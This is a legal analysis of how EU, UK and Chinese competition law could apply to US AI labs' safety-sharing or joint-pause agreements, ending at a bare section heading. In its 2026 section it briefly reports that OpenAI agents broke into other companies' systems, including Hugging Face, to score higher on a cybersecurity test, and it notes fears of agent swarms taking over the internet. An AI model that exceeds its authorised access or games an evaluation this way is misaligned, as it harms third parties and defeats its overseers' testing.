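# How EU, UK and Chinese Competition Law Reaches AI Safety Agreements Made Abroad

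## What competition law forbids and when it applies abroad

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids rival firms from making agreements that restrict competition and dominant firms from abusing their position. Most large economies have such a law, and many of these laws apply to some conduct abroad. This now matters in practice for AI because the companies that develop the most capable models (frontier labs) sell them in much of the world, and some researchers and labs want these rivals to cooperate on safety. They could share test results, follow common limits, or halt development if a model proves dangerous. If a few American companies agreed in California to do any of this, they could face questions from EU, UK and Chinese authorities even if US law allowed it.

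Three hypothetical agreements help show how the rules apply. In Agreement A, US labs share the results of their safety tests. In Agreement B, the same labs promise each other to pause development if a test reveals a specified dangerous capability. Agreement C contains the same commitment to pause, but is made at an international summit.

### What counts as an agreement

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that aim to restrict competition in the EU or have that result. The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 is a close copy. China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, also bans restrictive agreements among competitors. "Firm" here loosely means what EU lawyers call an undertaking, which is anything that carries on an economic activity. Hua and Belfield (2021),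 in *AI & Antitrust*, count non-profits as undertakings where private companies do, or could, provide the same service.

The European Commission enforces Article 101. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, two or more firms have an agreement if they have expressed a shared will to cooperate, even without a contract. Gentlemen's agreements and loose understandings have qualified. An agreement can also be unlawful even if no one carries it out. If Agreement B, a conditional pause, is unlawful, it is therefore unlawful from the day the labs make it, even if the pause is never triggered.

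A concerted practice falls short of an agreement, but rivals still knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competing. The Commission requires both contact between the rivals and later conduct on the market that the contact helped to cause. A law firm's summary of the guidelines, Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, notes that one company's disclosure of sensitive information can be enough contact if a rival asked for it or merely accepted it.

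A lab that pauses alone, for its own reasons, falls outside these rules, even if a competitor's bad news prompted the decision. But public statements may count as coordination. In a 2016 case on container shipping, the Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had broken Article 101 by publicly announcing future price increases, even without any direct agreement or covert contact. Having chief executives each read out a pledge at a summit, as in Agreement C, looks at least as coordinated. Hua and Belfield raise a similar concern about OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises (in the "Assist Clause") to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. They advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause, although such a promise does the most good when rivals make it too.

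### Restrictions by nature and by effect

Competition authorities condemn some agreements without having to prove that they affected the market. EU lawyers call these restrictions "by object", and the standard examples are price fixing, caps on output and payments to a rival to delay a product. Because this makes infringements much easier to prove, the European Commission accepts that it must interpret the category strictly, looking at the agreement's content, its objectives and its economic and legal context. An authority may consider what the parties intended, but it can find an anticompetitive object even if they had no bad intent.

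The authority judges all other agreements by their effects. It has to show that an agreement has had, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation, compared with what would have happened without it.

US law draws a similar distinction under different names. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American courts treat naked price fixing, market division and output restriction as illegal "per se", and weigh most other agreements under a "rule of reason". A US court that applies the per se rule does not weigh the benefits the parties claim. In the EU, however, firms whose agreement restricts competition by object may still plead the treaty's exemption, although Hua and Belfield regard success as difficult. Labs could therefore argue the safety case for a pause in the EU, but they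 would bear the burden of proof.

### How safety cooperation comes under the prohibition

Agreement A involves sharing test results and incident reports. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that most such sharing is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that seems right. The danger is that labs will also reveal information such as a release date, a pricing plan or a precise picture of what an unreleased model can do. A lab may be able to infer such things just from having access to a rival's unreleased model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the choice, though this is a guess.

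Common standards are a harder case. The Commission is fairly lenient about sustainability standards, but *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes two limits. A standard that disguises a limit on output, quality or innovation can be a restriction by object, and an agreement to limit the output of the products concerned does not count as a sustainability standard. This is only an analogy for AI safety standards, but it suggests that labs could adopt a common testing method with much less risk than a common score above which nobody may release a model.

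Applying competition law to Agreement B requires little analogy. Article 101's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and China's statute likewise lists agreements among competitors that restrict the development of new technology or products. The closest precedent is probably the European Commission's Car Emissions decision of 2021. Five carmakers had been working together, ostensibly to develop components for a new system that cleans exhaust gases. They agreed not to make the system clean better than the law required, and the Commission treated this as a cartel that restricted technical development. The carmakers were holding back a public benefit, whereas labs that paused development would say they were holding back a public danger. That difference ought to count when an authority looks at the agreement's objectives,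 and again if the labs plead an exemption, but the labs would still be competitors that had agreed to develop less than they could.

How labs organise a pause considerably affects their legal risk. Felstead applies US law to four designs from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but with no commitment to anyone, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract among the labs is the riskiest design, because a court could condemn it per se as an output restriction. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause whenever the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. One lab's failure would still restrict another's output, but if the auditor were independent and applied objective tests, the labs could argue for the rule of reason. A pause that a statute or regulation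 requires does not violate US antitrust law.

### Jurisdiction is not illegality

EU, UK and Chinese law all exempt some agreements that restrict competition. EU law exempts an agreement that brings objective benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. UK law sets essentially the same four conditions. China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts listed kinds of agreement, including some that improve technology or serve the public interest, if the parties can prove that the agreement meets the law's conditions.

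An agreement can be subject to a competition law without breaking it. Agreement A could fall under Article 101 because it affects customers in Germany, and still be lawful there. An agreement that the Commission would otherwise condemn under Article 101 may also fall outside it because its connection with Europe is too weak. Whether a state's law applies depends on the agreement's connection with that state. If the law does apply, the agreement's legality then depends on what it does to competition and whether an exemption covers it.

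States rely on three main kinds of connection to apply their competition law. The oldest is territory, which covers conduct inside the state, such as a cartel meeting in a Paris hotel. The second is implementation, where firms carry out inside the territory an agreement they made outside it. This is the EU's "implementation test". The most contested is effects, where a state relies only on the consequences the firms caused there, even though they may have done nothing inside it.

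### Alcoa and the effects doctrine

The classic statement of the effects doctrine is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, made the final decision because too few Supreme Court justices could hear the case.

The relevant part of the case concerned a cartel called the Alliance. In 1931 one French, two German, one Swiss and one British aluminium producer, together with Aluminum Limited of Canada, set up a company in Switzerland that gave each member a production quota for every share it held. In 1936 they replaced the fixed quotas with allowances that a member could exceed by paying a royalty. The royalty rose with the excess, and the Alliance divided the money among the members. The members had agreed to leave imports into the United States out of the 1931 quotas, but in 1936 they agreed to count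 them towards the new allowances.

That change decided the case. The Second Circuit took it as settled that a state may impose liability even on foreigners for conduct abroad "that has consequences within its borders which the state reprehends". But the judges observed that almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and that Congress could not have meant to outlaw every agreement to make such a cut, given the "international complications" that would follow. They therefore required both an intention to affect American imports and an actual effect on them.

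The evidence of an effect was thin. Average annual imports had more than doubled, from about 15 million pounds in 1932–1935 to about 33 million from 1936 to early 1938, but had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of American production. The court declined to infer anything from either figure. Because the government had proved intent, the court shifted the burden to Limited, which could not show that the agreement had *not* restricted imports. The court reasoned that a general restraint on production will, other things being equal, affect all markets evenly.

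That reasoning fits Agreement B well. A lab can withhold a finished model from one country and sell it in another, but it can hardly pause a model's training for America alone. The labs could reply that they never aimed at European customers, which would be a serious defence under *Alcoa*.

Other governments, especially Britain's, objected to the doctrine. They said the United States was punishing conduct that was lawful where it took place, and using unusually aggressive tools to do so, including triple damages for private plaintiffs. Britain, Canada, Australia and France passed blocking statutes, which forbid firms to comply with certain foreign laws or orders, or allow ministers to forbid it. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 also bars British courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages.

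In 1993 the US Supreme Court considered claims that reinsurers in London had conspired to restrict the insurance available in the United States. The British government supported the reinsurers, arguing that Parliament had its own regime for the London market. The Court held that US antitrust law applies to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. The majority saw no true conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require what American law forbade and the reinsurers could have obeyed both. If European courts reasoned the same way, a pause that the US government permitted but did not require would have no protection from EU competition law.

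The idea spread to China, whose statute has contained an effects rule since 2008, and to the EU, whose highest court accepted a "qualified-effects test" in 2017. That test requires the effects to be immediate, substantial and foreseeable. The UK added an effects rule to its cartel law in 2024. Much of the debate has since shifted to comity, the practice by which authorities take account of each other's laws and sometimes refrain from enforcing their own.

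### Making law, deciding cases and enforcing them

"Jurisdiction" covers three separate powers, and a state may have one without the others. Congress used the power to make law when it passed a statute broad enough to cover quotas set in Switzerland. The power to decide cases depends on having the defendant before the court, so the *Alcoa* injunction against future cartels applied to Limited but not to the other members of the Alliance.

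The main difficulty in applying competition law abroad is enforcement. In 1952 a federal court in New York ordered the British chemical company ICI to transfer British nylon patents to the American company DuPont, after finding that the two had divided markets between them. British Nylon Spinners, which had rights under those patents, went to the English courts, and the Court of Appeal forbade ICI to comply.

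The same limit would stop the Commission from sending inspectors into an office in San Francisco. It matters less for a lab with European customers and subsidiaries, because the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and collect the fine from assets within its reach.

### What scholars have written about AI labs

Most of the literature on AI safety cooperation considers one legal system at a time. Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law, with occasional references to the UK. Their analysis of agreements and restrictions remains useful, although the Commission has since replaced the guidelines they relied on. They discuss jurisdiction only briefly, arguing that the Commission's power over an agreement between two US labs is "likely to be established" because AI markets are probably global, so any agreement will have "direct or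 knock-on effects" on EU trade, and because the big labs have European subsidiaries.

Neither reason is sufficient as stated. A knock-on effect may not be immediate or foreseeable, and it resembles the repercussions that the *Alcoa* judges refused to count. The doctrine on subsidiaries that Hua and Belfield cite makes a foreign parent liable for what its EU subsidiary did. It is much less clear that Article 101 applies to a promise the parent made in California just because the parent has an office in Dublin.

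Felstead covers US federal law and leaves a comparison of the Assist Clause under US, EU and Australian law to a later paper. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend a 1993 statute on joint research to cover safety pauses, or copy the antitrust exemption that already protects sharing information about cyber threats. The US agencies could also issue new guidelines, or review a particular plan at the labs' request. Any of these steps might reassure a lab's American lawyers, but none would bind the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) or China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

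## The US labs' 2026 proposal to slow down together

In 2026 the leading American labs went from discussing a coordinated slowdown to publicly proposing one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first to do so. By late June its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. The institute wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner".

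*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions that the institute attached. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The institute saw little use in one lab pausing alone, since that would mostly change which company was ahead.

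No other lab had accepted the proposal, so it was not yet an agreement. But the institute had described a pause in which each lab stops because its rivals have promised to stop too, which is the version that raises the competition law problem.

The labs' staff took up the idea in July, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Because OpenAI paused alone, the pause raised no competition issue. Altman also said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

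On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. US antitrust law generally lets rivals petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so the request itself carried little antitrust risk.

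### Amodei's essay and the other labs' replies

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason for concern was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

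The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

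Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. He said it would help if the US government mediated the talks or at least allowed them, which would require it to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But a limit that leaves room for growth is still a quota, and the aluminium producers in *Alcoa* had quotas too. A milder limit would mainly help later, when the labs had to show that they had restricted competition no more than necessary. A claimant could also cite the essay's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers to a faster rival. By removing that risk, an agreement would both help safety and restrict competition.

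The other labs answered the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied in support.

Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

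These statements carry different legal weight. Letting in evaluators does not reduce what a lab develops or sells, and Musk only endorsed an opinion. When Altman spoke of not waiting, he meant starting work on giving the public confidence in safety, which need not include a shared limit on the pace of development. Lehane's confirmation is the most awkward for the labs because it establishes that three competitors were in private contact. Whether that contact was lawful would depend on what they discussed. Comparing training schedules would be much riskier legally than comparing test methods, which would be close to Agreement A.

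### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow how fast they improve competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against restrictive agreements. Subscribers would then get less for their money than they would under competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

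The complaint draws only on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver showed that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without one showed intent. This argument is uncomfortable for any firm that wants to raise a legal doubt openly before acting, although a court may see nothing incriminating in asking whether a plan is lawful.

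The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own accountability with collective restraint, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object if a company slows down by itself, asks for regulation or seeks an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Both sides say they are worried about safety, but they disagree about whether competition helps.

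The plaintiffs have a stronger claim that the labs agreed on something than that they agreed to slow down. Since 2007, US antitrust plaintiffs have had to plead facts that make an actual agreement plausible, because parallel behaviour alone is lawful. Altman's public promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is close to an accepted offer, but it concerns access for auditors. The published statements name no maximum rate of progress, no date and no model that anyone would hold back. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is hard if the labs keep releasing better models. Evidence about the private talks could fill some of these gaps if the case reaches discovery. When Stan described the complaint on 20 September, it was two days old and its allegations were untested.

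A European claimant might rely on the looser idea of a concerted practice, though public announcements raise evidential problems of their own.

### How Washington responded

The Trump administration gave the labs little encouragement. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation on social media, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and wondered why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. On 19 September he announced an AI task force and a future "AI czar" but gave few details. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors.

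Some in Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. As the *Buist* plaintiffs pointed out on 18 September, Congress had still not enacted any exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support letting such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. He expected them to collude and stifle competition.

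The White House did support a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. As in Agreement C, competitors signed a common text with a government present. But internal controls and audits restrict competition far less than a promise to stop developing models.

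By November Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

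Such a law would largely remove the American antitrust problem, but it seemed unlikely to pass soon. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Whether the labs need a waiver

People in this debate sometimes mean different things by a waiver. Amodei asked for protection for certain conversations, while Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Protection for conversations would let the labs legally negotiate a common limit, but it would not clearly protect them once they adopted that limit.

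The waiver's protection also depends on who grants it. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, could promise not to sue, but that would not bind state attorneys general or stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Informal approval would protect the labs even less. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price. The labs would need an Act of Congress for reliable protection in the US.

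Felstead gives the fullest legal case for acting. A pause works only if the labs commit to it, notify one another when a test goes wrong, verify compliance and punish defectors. Each of these features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are, so a better-designed pause is easier to challenge.

Even if a court weighed the pause under the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Labs that say competition is making AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

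Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. This has some merit, since people can't escape a catastrophe caused by someone else's model by switching providers, as a client can with a bad engineer. But a lab that relied on this argument would still risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out whether a judge agreed.

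Others want Congress to remove some of this uncertainty. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. The Department of Justice and the FTC have also opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration among competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI labs' safety work.

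Some lawyers, however, think the labs already have more freedom than they assume. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes leave room for collective safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. The argument is persuasive for evaluators and test results, but it is harder to see an existing route that would safely cover a binding limit on development.

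Critics of the companies object to the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, a slowdown agreed while Anthropic leads could help preserve its lead.

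The claim that a waiver would shield incumbents is stronger for some agreements than for others. If four leading labs only slow down, companies outside the agreement can catch up, and the Anthropic Institute itself warned that this could leave everyone less safe. The agreement looks more like protection for incumbents if the leaders also write standards that newcomers must meet, or use safety talks to learn about each other's products. Felstead, who favours a narrow mechanism, shares part of this worry and opposes any general dispensation for AI labs.

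The proposal hardly mentioned Europe, although an American waiver would not bind European authorities. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that the September essay never mentions it. Some of what Amodei wanted was already EU law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A lab that does these things because the Act requires them is not colluding. But the reports go to a regulator rather than to other labs, and none of the duties Constantin lists requires labs to develop AI at a common pace.

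Constantin adds that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that, as of 12 September, nobody had asked it for clearance. Labs must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for exemption under Article 101. The Commission can still declare on its own initiative that the Article 101 prohibition does not apply to an agreement, but firms have no right to such a decision.

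### Agreements A, B and C defined

It is unclear from the public record what, if anything, the labs have agreed about pace, so the three hypothetical agreements need fixed terms. In each, the parties are four competing American labs that sell their models in the EU and the UK and have subsidiaries there, but don't sell directly in mainland China. Congress has passed no antitrust exemption, and no government has ordered the labs to do anything.

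| | Agreement A | Agreement B | Agreement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Each lab sends the others its safety test results and reports of serious incidents. The labs do not exchange prices, release dates or training plans. | All four labs stop training and releasing models more capable than the best they already sell. They may keep selling existing models and continue safety research. | Same as B |
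| Trigger | A lab completes a safety test or has a serious incident. | An independent evaluator finds that any one lab's model can design and build its successor without human help. | Same as B |
| Duration | Two years, renewable | The agreement lasts two years. A pause ends when the evaluator confirms that agreed safeguards work, or after six months at the latest. | Same as B |
| Form and place | Written contract, signed in San Francisco | Written contract, signed in San Francisco | Public pledge by the four chief executives at a summit in Geneva |
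| Role of governments | None | None | The governments attending, including that of the United States, invite and welcome the pledge but do not require it. |

Agreement B resembles the Anthropic Institute's June statement more than Amodei's September essay, because it involves a full stop. It is also much narrower than a general slowdown, since the labs may never reach the trigger. An outsider runs the tests, but the labs promise the pause to each other, so one lab's bad result stops all four. The pause applies worldwide, so European customers lose the next models but keep the ones they already have.

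Geneva was deliberately chosen as the place to sign Agreement C. Switzerland is outside the EU, the UK and China, so signing there gives the European Commission, the CMA and SAMR no territorial claim.

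## Wood Pulp: agreements made abroad and carried out in Europe

Under the EU's implementation test, Article 101 can apply to an agreement signed in San Francisco or Geneva if the parties carry it out in the EU. The test comes from *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, in which the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that European competition law could apply to a group of foreign pulp producers. In 1993 the Court ruled on whether the producers had colluded, and rejected most of the Commission's case against them.

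### The producers and the Commission's case

Bleached sulphate pulp is a raw material for finer grades of paper. In 1981, suppliers delivered about 6.1 million tonnes of it to the European Community, the EU's forerunner, where mills produced barely 0.7 million tonnes. Most of the rest came from Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. Producers usually announced their prices to customers, agents and the trade press a few weeks before each quarter.

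In its *Commission Decision of 19 December 1984*, the European Commission found that the firms had announced the same or nearly the same prices for north-west Europe for long stretches between 1976 and 1981, while their costs, stocks and exchange rates moved in different directions. It concluded that 41 producers and two trade associations, all registered outside the Community, had coordinated their prices. The coordination covered about two-thirds of shipments of this pulp to the Community and some 60 per cent of consumption there. According to *Wood Pulp* (Gubner, 1990), the Commission fined 36 of the 43 firms and associations a total of more than 4 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

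Finnish, American and Canadian companies challenged the decision in court, but none of the Swedish producers it covered joined them. The challengers pointed to a 1972 case on dyestuffs, in which the Court had applied competition law to foreign parent companies on the basis of what their subsidiaries did inside the Community. They argued that the Commission was now relying only on the economic repercussions of conduct abroad, and that international law did not allow this.

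### Forming an agreement and implementing it

The European Court of Justice divided an infringement into two steps, forming an agreement and implementing it, and held that the place of implementation was decisive. Otherwise, firms could escape the prohibition simply by forming their agreements elsewhere. The pulp producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling to buyers there at coordinated prices. It made no difference whether they had used subsidiaries, agents or branches to reach those buyers. On this view, the Community was exercising ordinary territorial jurisdiction, because the sales took place on its territory.

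Under the ruling, Hua and Belfield's argument from the big labs' European subsidiaries is unnecessary, because the implementation test would apply equally to a lab with no office in Europe whose customers all subscribed online. Running the model on servers in Oregon probably wouldn't matter either, because the Court looked at where the purchasers were established. A company in Lyon that pays for access to a model is a European purchaser, just as a paper mill there would be.

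It is less certain how much the test requires beyond a sale. Gubner thinks that once the Commission has shown coordination, sales into the Community are the only connection it needs, and that the Court had in substance adopted the effects doctrine under another name. Gubner also worried that such a broad idea of conduct could serve protectionism. But the implementation and effects tests can still give different answers. A foreign cartel that sells nothing in Europe may raise world prices and so hurt European buyers, yet it is hard to see what it has implemented in Europe.

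### Darmon's effects test and the export association

Advocates General give the Court an independent opinion before it decides a case. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1988) proposed that the Court adopt an effects test instead. As Gubner describes the test, European law would apply to conduct abroad whose effects in the Community were direct and immediate, reasonably foreseeable, and substantial. The formula came from another Advocate General's opinion in the dyestuffs case. Darmon found nothing in international law that forbade the test. The British government, which had intervened in *Wood Pulp*, wanted some territorial link instead.

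The Court did not need to rule on Darmon's test because it found that the agreements had been implemented inside the Community. It first accepted a test of this kind in 2017.

The choice did affect one party, an American export association known as KEA. Its members met to agree minimum export prices, and a unanimous vote of those present bound the absent members too. A member could later quote a lower price if it told KEA's manager first. KEA itself made and sold nothing. Darmon would have held that European law applied to it because its price recommendations had effects in Europe. The Court rejected the members' objections to jurisdiction but annulled the decision against KEA, because KEA's recommendations could not be distinguished from its members' own agreements and it had played no separate part in implementing those agreements.

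An industry body that hosted talks about a pause might not get the same treatment. In 2015 the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in products it did not trade. The independent evaluator in Agreement B is in a better position than AC-Treuhand was, provided it only runs tests and reports the results.

### What a US waiver would do in Europe

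The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts export associations from US antitrust law in certain circumstances, because Congress wanted to promote exports. KEA's members also argued that the Community had damaged this American interest by fining them. They relied on a principle of non-interference, under which two states must each use their powers with moderation if their rules subject someone to contradictory orders.

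The European Court of Justice did not decide whether international law contains such a principle, because US and European law did not impose contradictory requirements on the producers. The Webb-Pomerene Act allowed American producers to form an export cartel but did not require them to, so any of them could have obeyed both legal systems by setting its own prices. The Court added that the US authorities had raised no objection about a conflict of jurisdiction when the Commission consulted them.

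An antitrust waiver for AI labs would likewise permit coordination without requiring it. Even if Congress exempted an entire coordinated pause, which is more than Amodei requested, each lab would remain free to keep training. A lab could comply with both American and European law by staying out of the agreement, so the waiver would not change how Article 101 applies. There is also no obvious European counterpart to request. Constantin points out that the European Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

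The Court's reasoning depended on whether the producers had a choice, not on whether the American policy was a good one, so the labs couldn't answer it by showing that a safety waiver is better policy than the Webb-Pomerene Act. They could still fairly argue that the two differ. The Act lets American firms do to foreign customers what they may not do to customers at home, and Europe had no reason to tolerate it. A safety waiver would permit a restriction that fell just as heavily on Americans, for a purpose many European governments share. That difference might persuade the Commission to leave the labs alone or to look favourably on their case for an exemption. Washington could also formally object to a European investigation, which it didn't do for KEA's members. But the Court mentioned that silence only as a further point, so an objection might carry more diplomatic than legal weight. An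 American order to pause would raise the separate defence of compulsion.

Some Canadian producers relied on comity, arguing that the Commission had infringed Canada's sovereignty by offering to reduce fines for firms that gave undertakings about their future conduct. The Court dismissed the argument in one sentence, treating it as another challenge to jurisdiction, which it had already upheld. This answer is thin, because comity matters mainly when a state has jurisdiction and must decide whether to use it. American appeal courts had by then listed factors for that decision, including the degree of conflict with foreign law and the relative importance of the effects in each country, but *Wood Pulp* contains nothing comparable. A lab can ask the Commission to hold back as a matter of policy, but the judgment gives it no right to restraint.

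The Finnish producers argued that Finland's free trade agreement with the Community displaced the Community's ordinary competition rules, because it had its own competition clause and consultation procedure. The Court disagreed, because the treaty assumed that each side had its own competition rules to apply. A summit communiqué welcoming the pledge in Agreement C is most unlikely to displace those rules, since even a binding treaty with a competition clause did not.

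### Promises made in public

The 1988 judgment left open whether the producers had colluded. The European Commission had some records of meetings and telexes, but its main case rested on the pattern of prices and the producers' quarterly price announcements. A producer that gave its new price to the trade press weeks in advance knew rivals would read it in time to match it. The Commission therefore treated the announcements as at least an indirect exchange of information, which made the market "artificially transparent".

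That case largely failed in the European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993). The Court held that announcing a price to customers did not in itself reduce a producer's uncertainty about what its rivals would do, since it could not be sure when it announced the price that they would follow. It also held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. Economists appointed by the Court offered a different explanation. Paper makers wanted to know their costs early, and prices became known quickly because buyers talked to several sellers and some sellers shared agents. A producer could therefore match a rival's price without any agreement. The Court annulled the finding that the producers had colluded on announced prices.

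This protects AI labs, though less broadly than it may seem. If three labs delayed their next models within a month of one another, a European authority with no other evidence would have to rule out innocent explanations before finding that they had colluded. The labs might have reacted to the same alarming incident, a chip shortage, or pressure from the same regulator. A lab that announces its own release policy, and intends to follow it whatever the others do, is in a similar position to a pulp producer that tells customers its price for the next quarter.

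A statement that a lab will slow down *if its rivals do*, however, is of little use to customers, while rivals learn from it exactly what they must do to bring about a slowdown. The 1993 reasoning depended on a producer remaining uncertain about its rivals, and a conditional offer followed by public acceptances removes much of that uncertainty. The exchange between Amodei and Altman in September 2026 falls somewhere in between, because Altman promised to match only the commitment on evaluators. Private contact of the kind Lehane confirmed weakens the defence further, because an authority that can prove what competitors said to one another need not infer an agreement from parallel behaviour.

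None of this helps with Agreements B and C, because an authority would have the contract or the public pledge and would not need to infer anything.

### Applying the test to Agreements A and B

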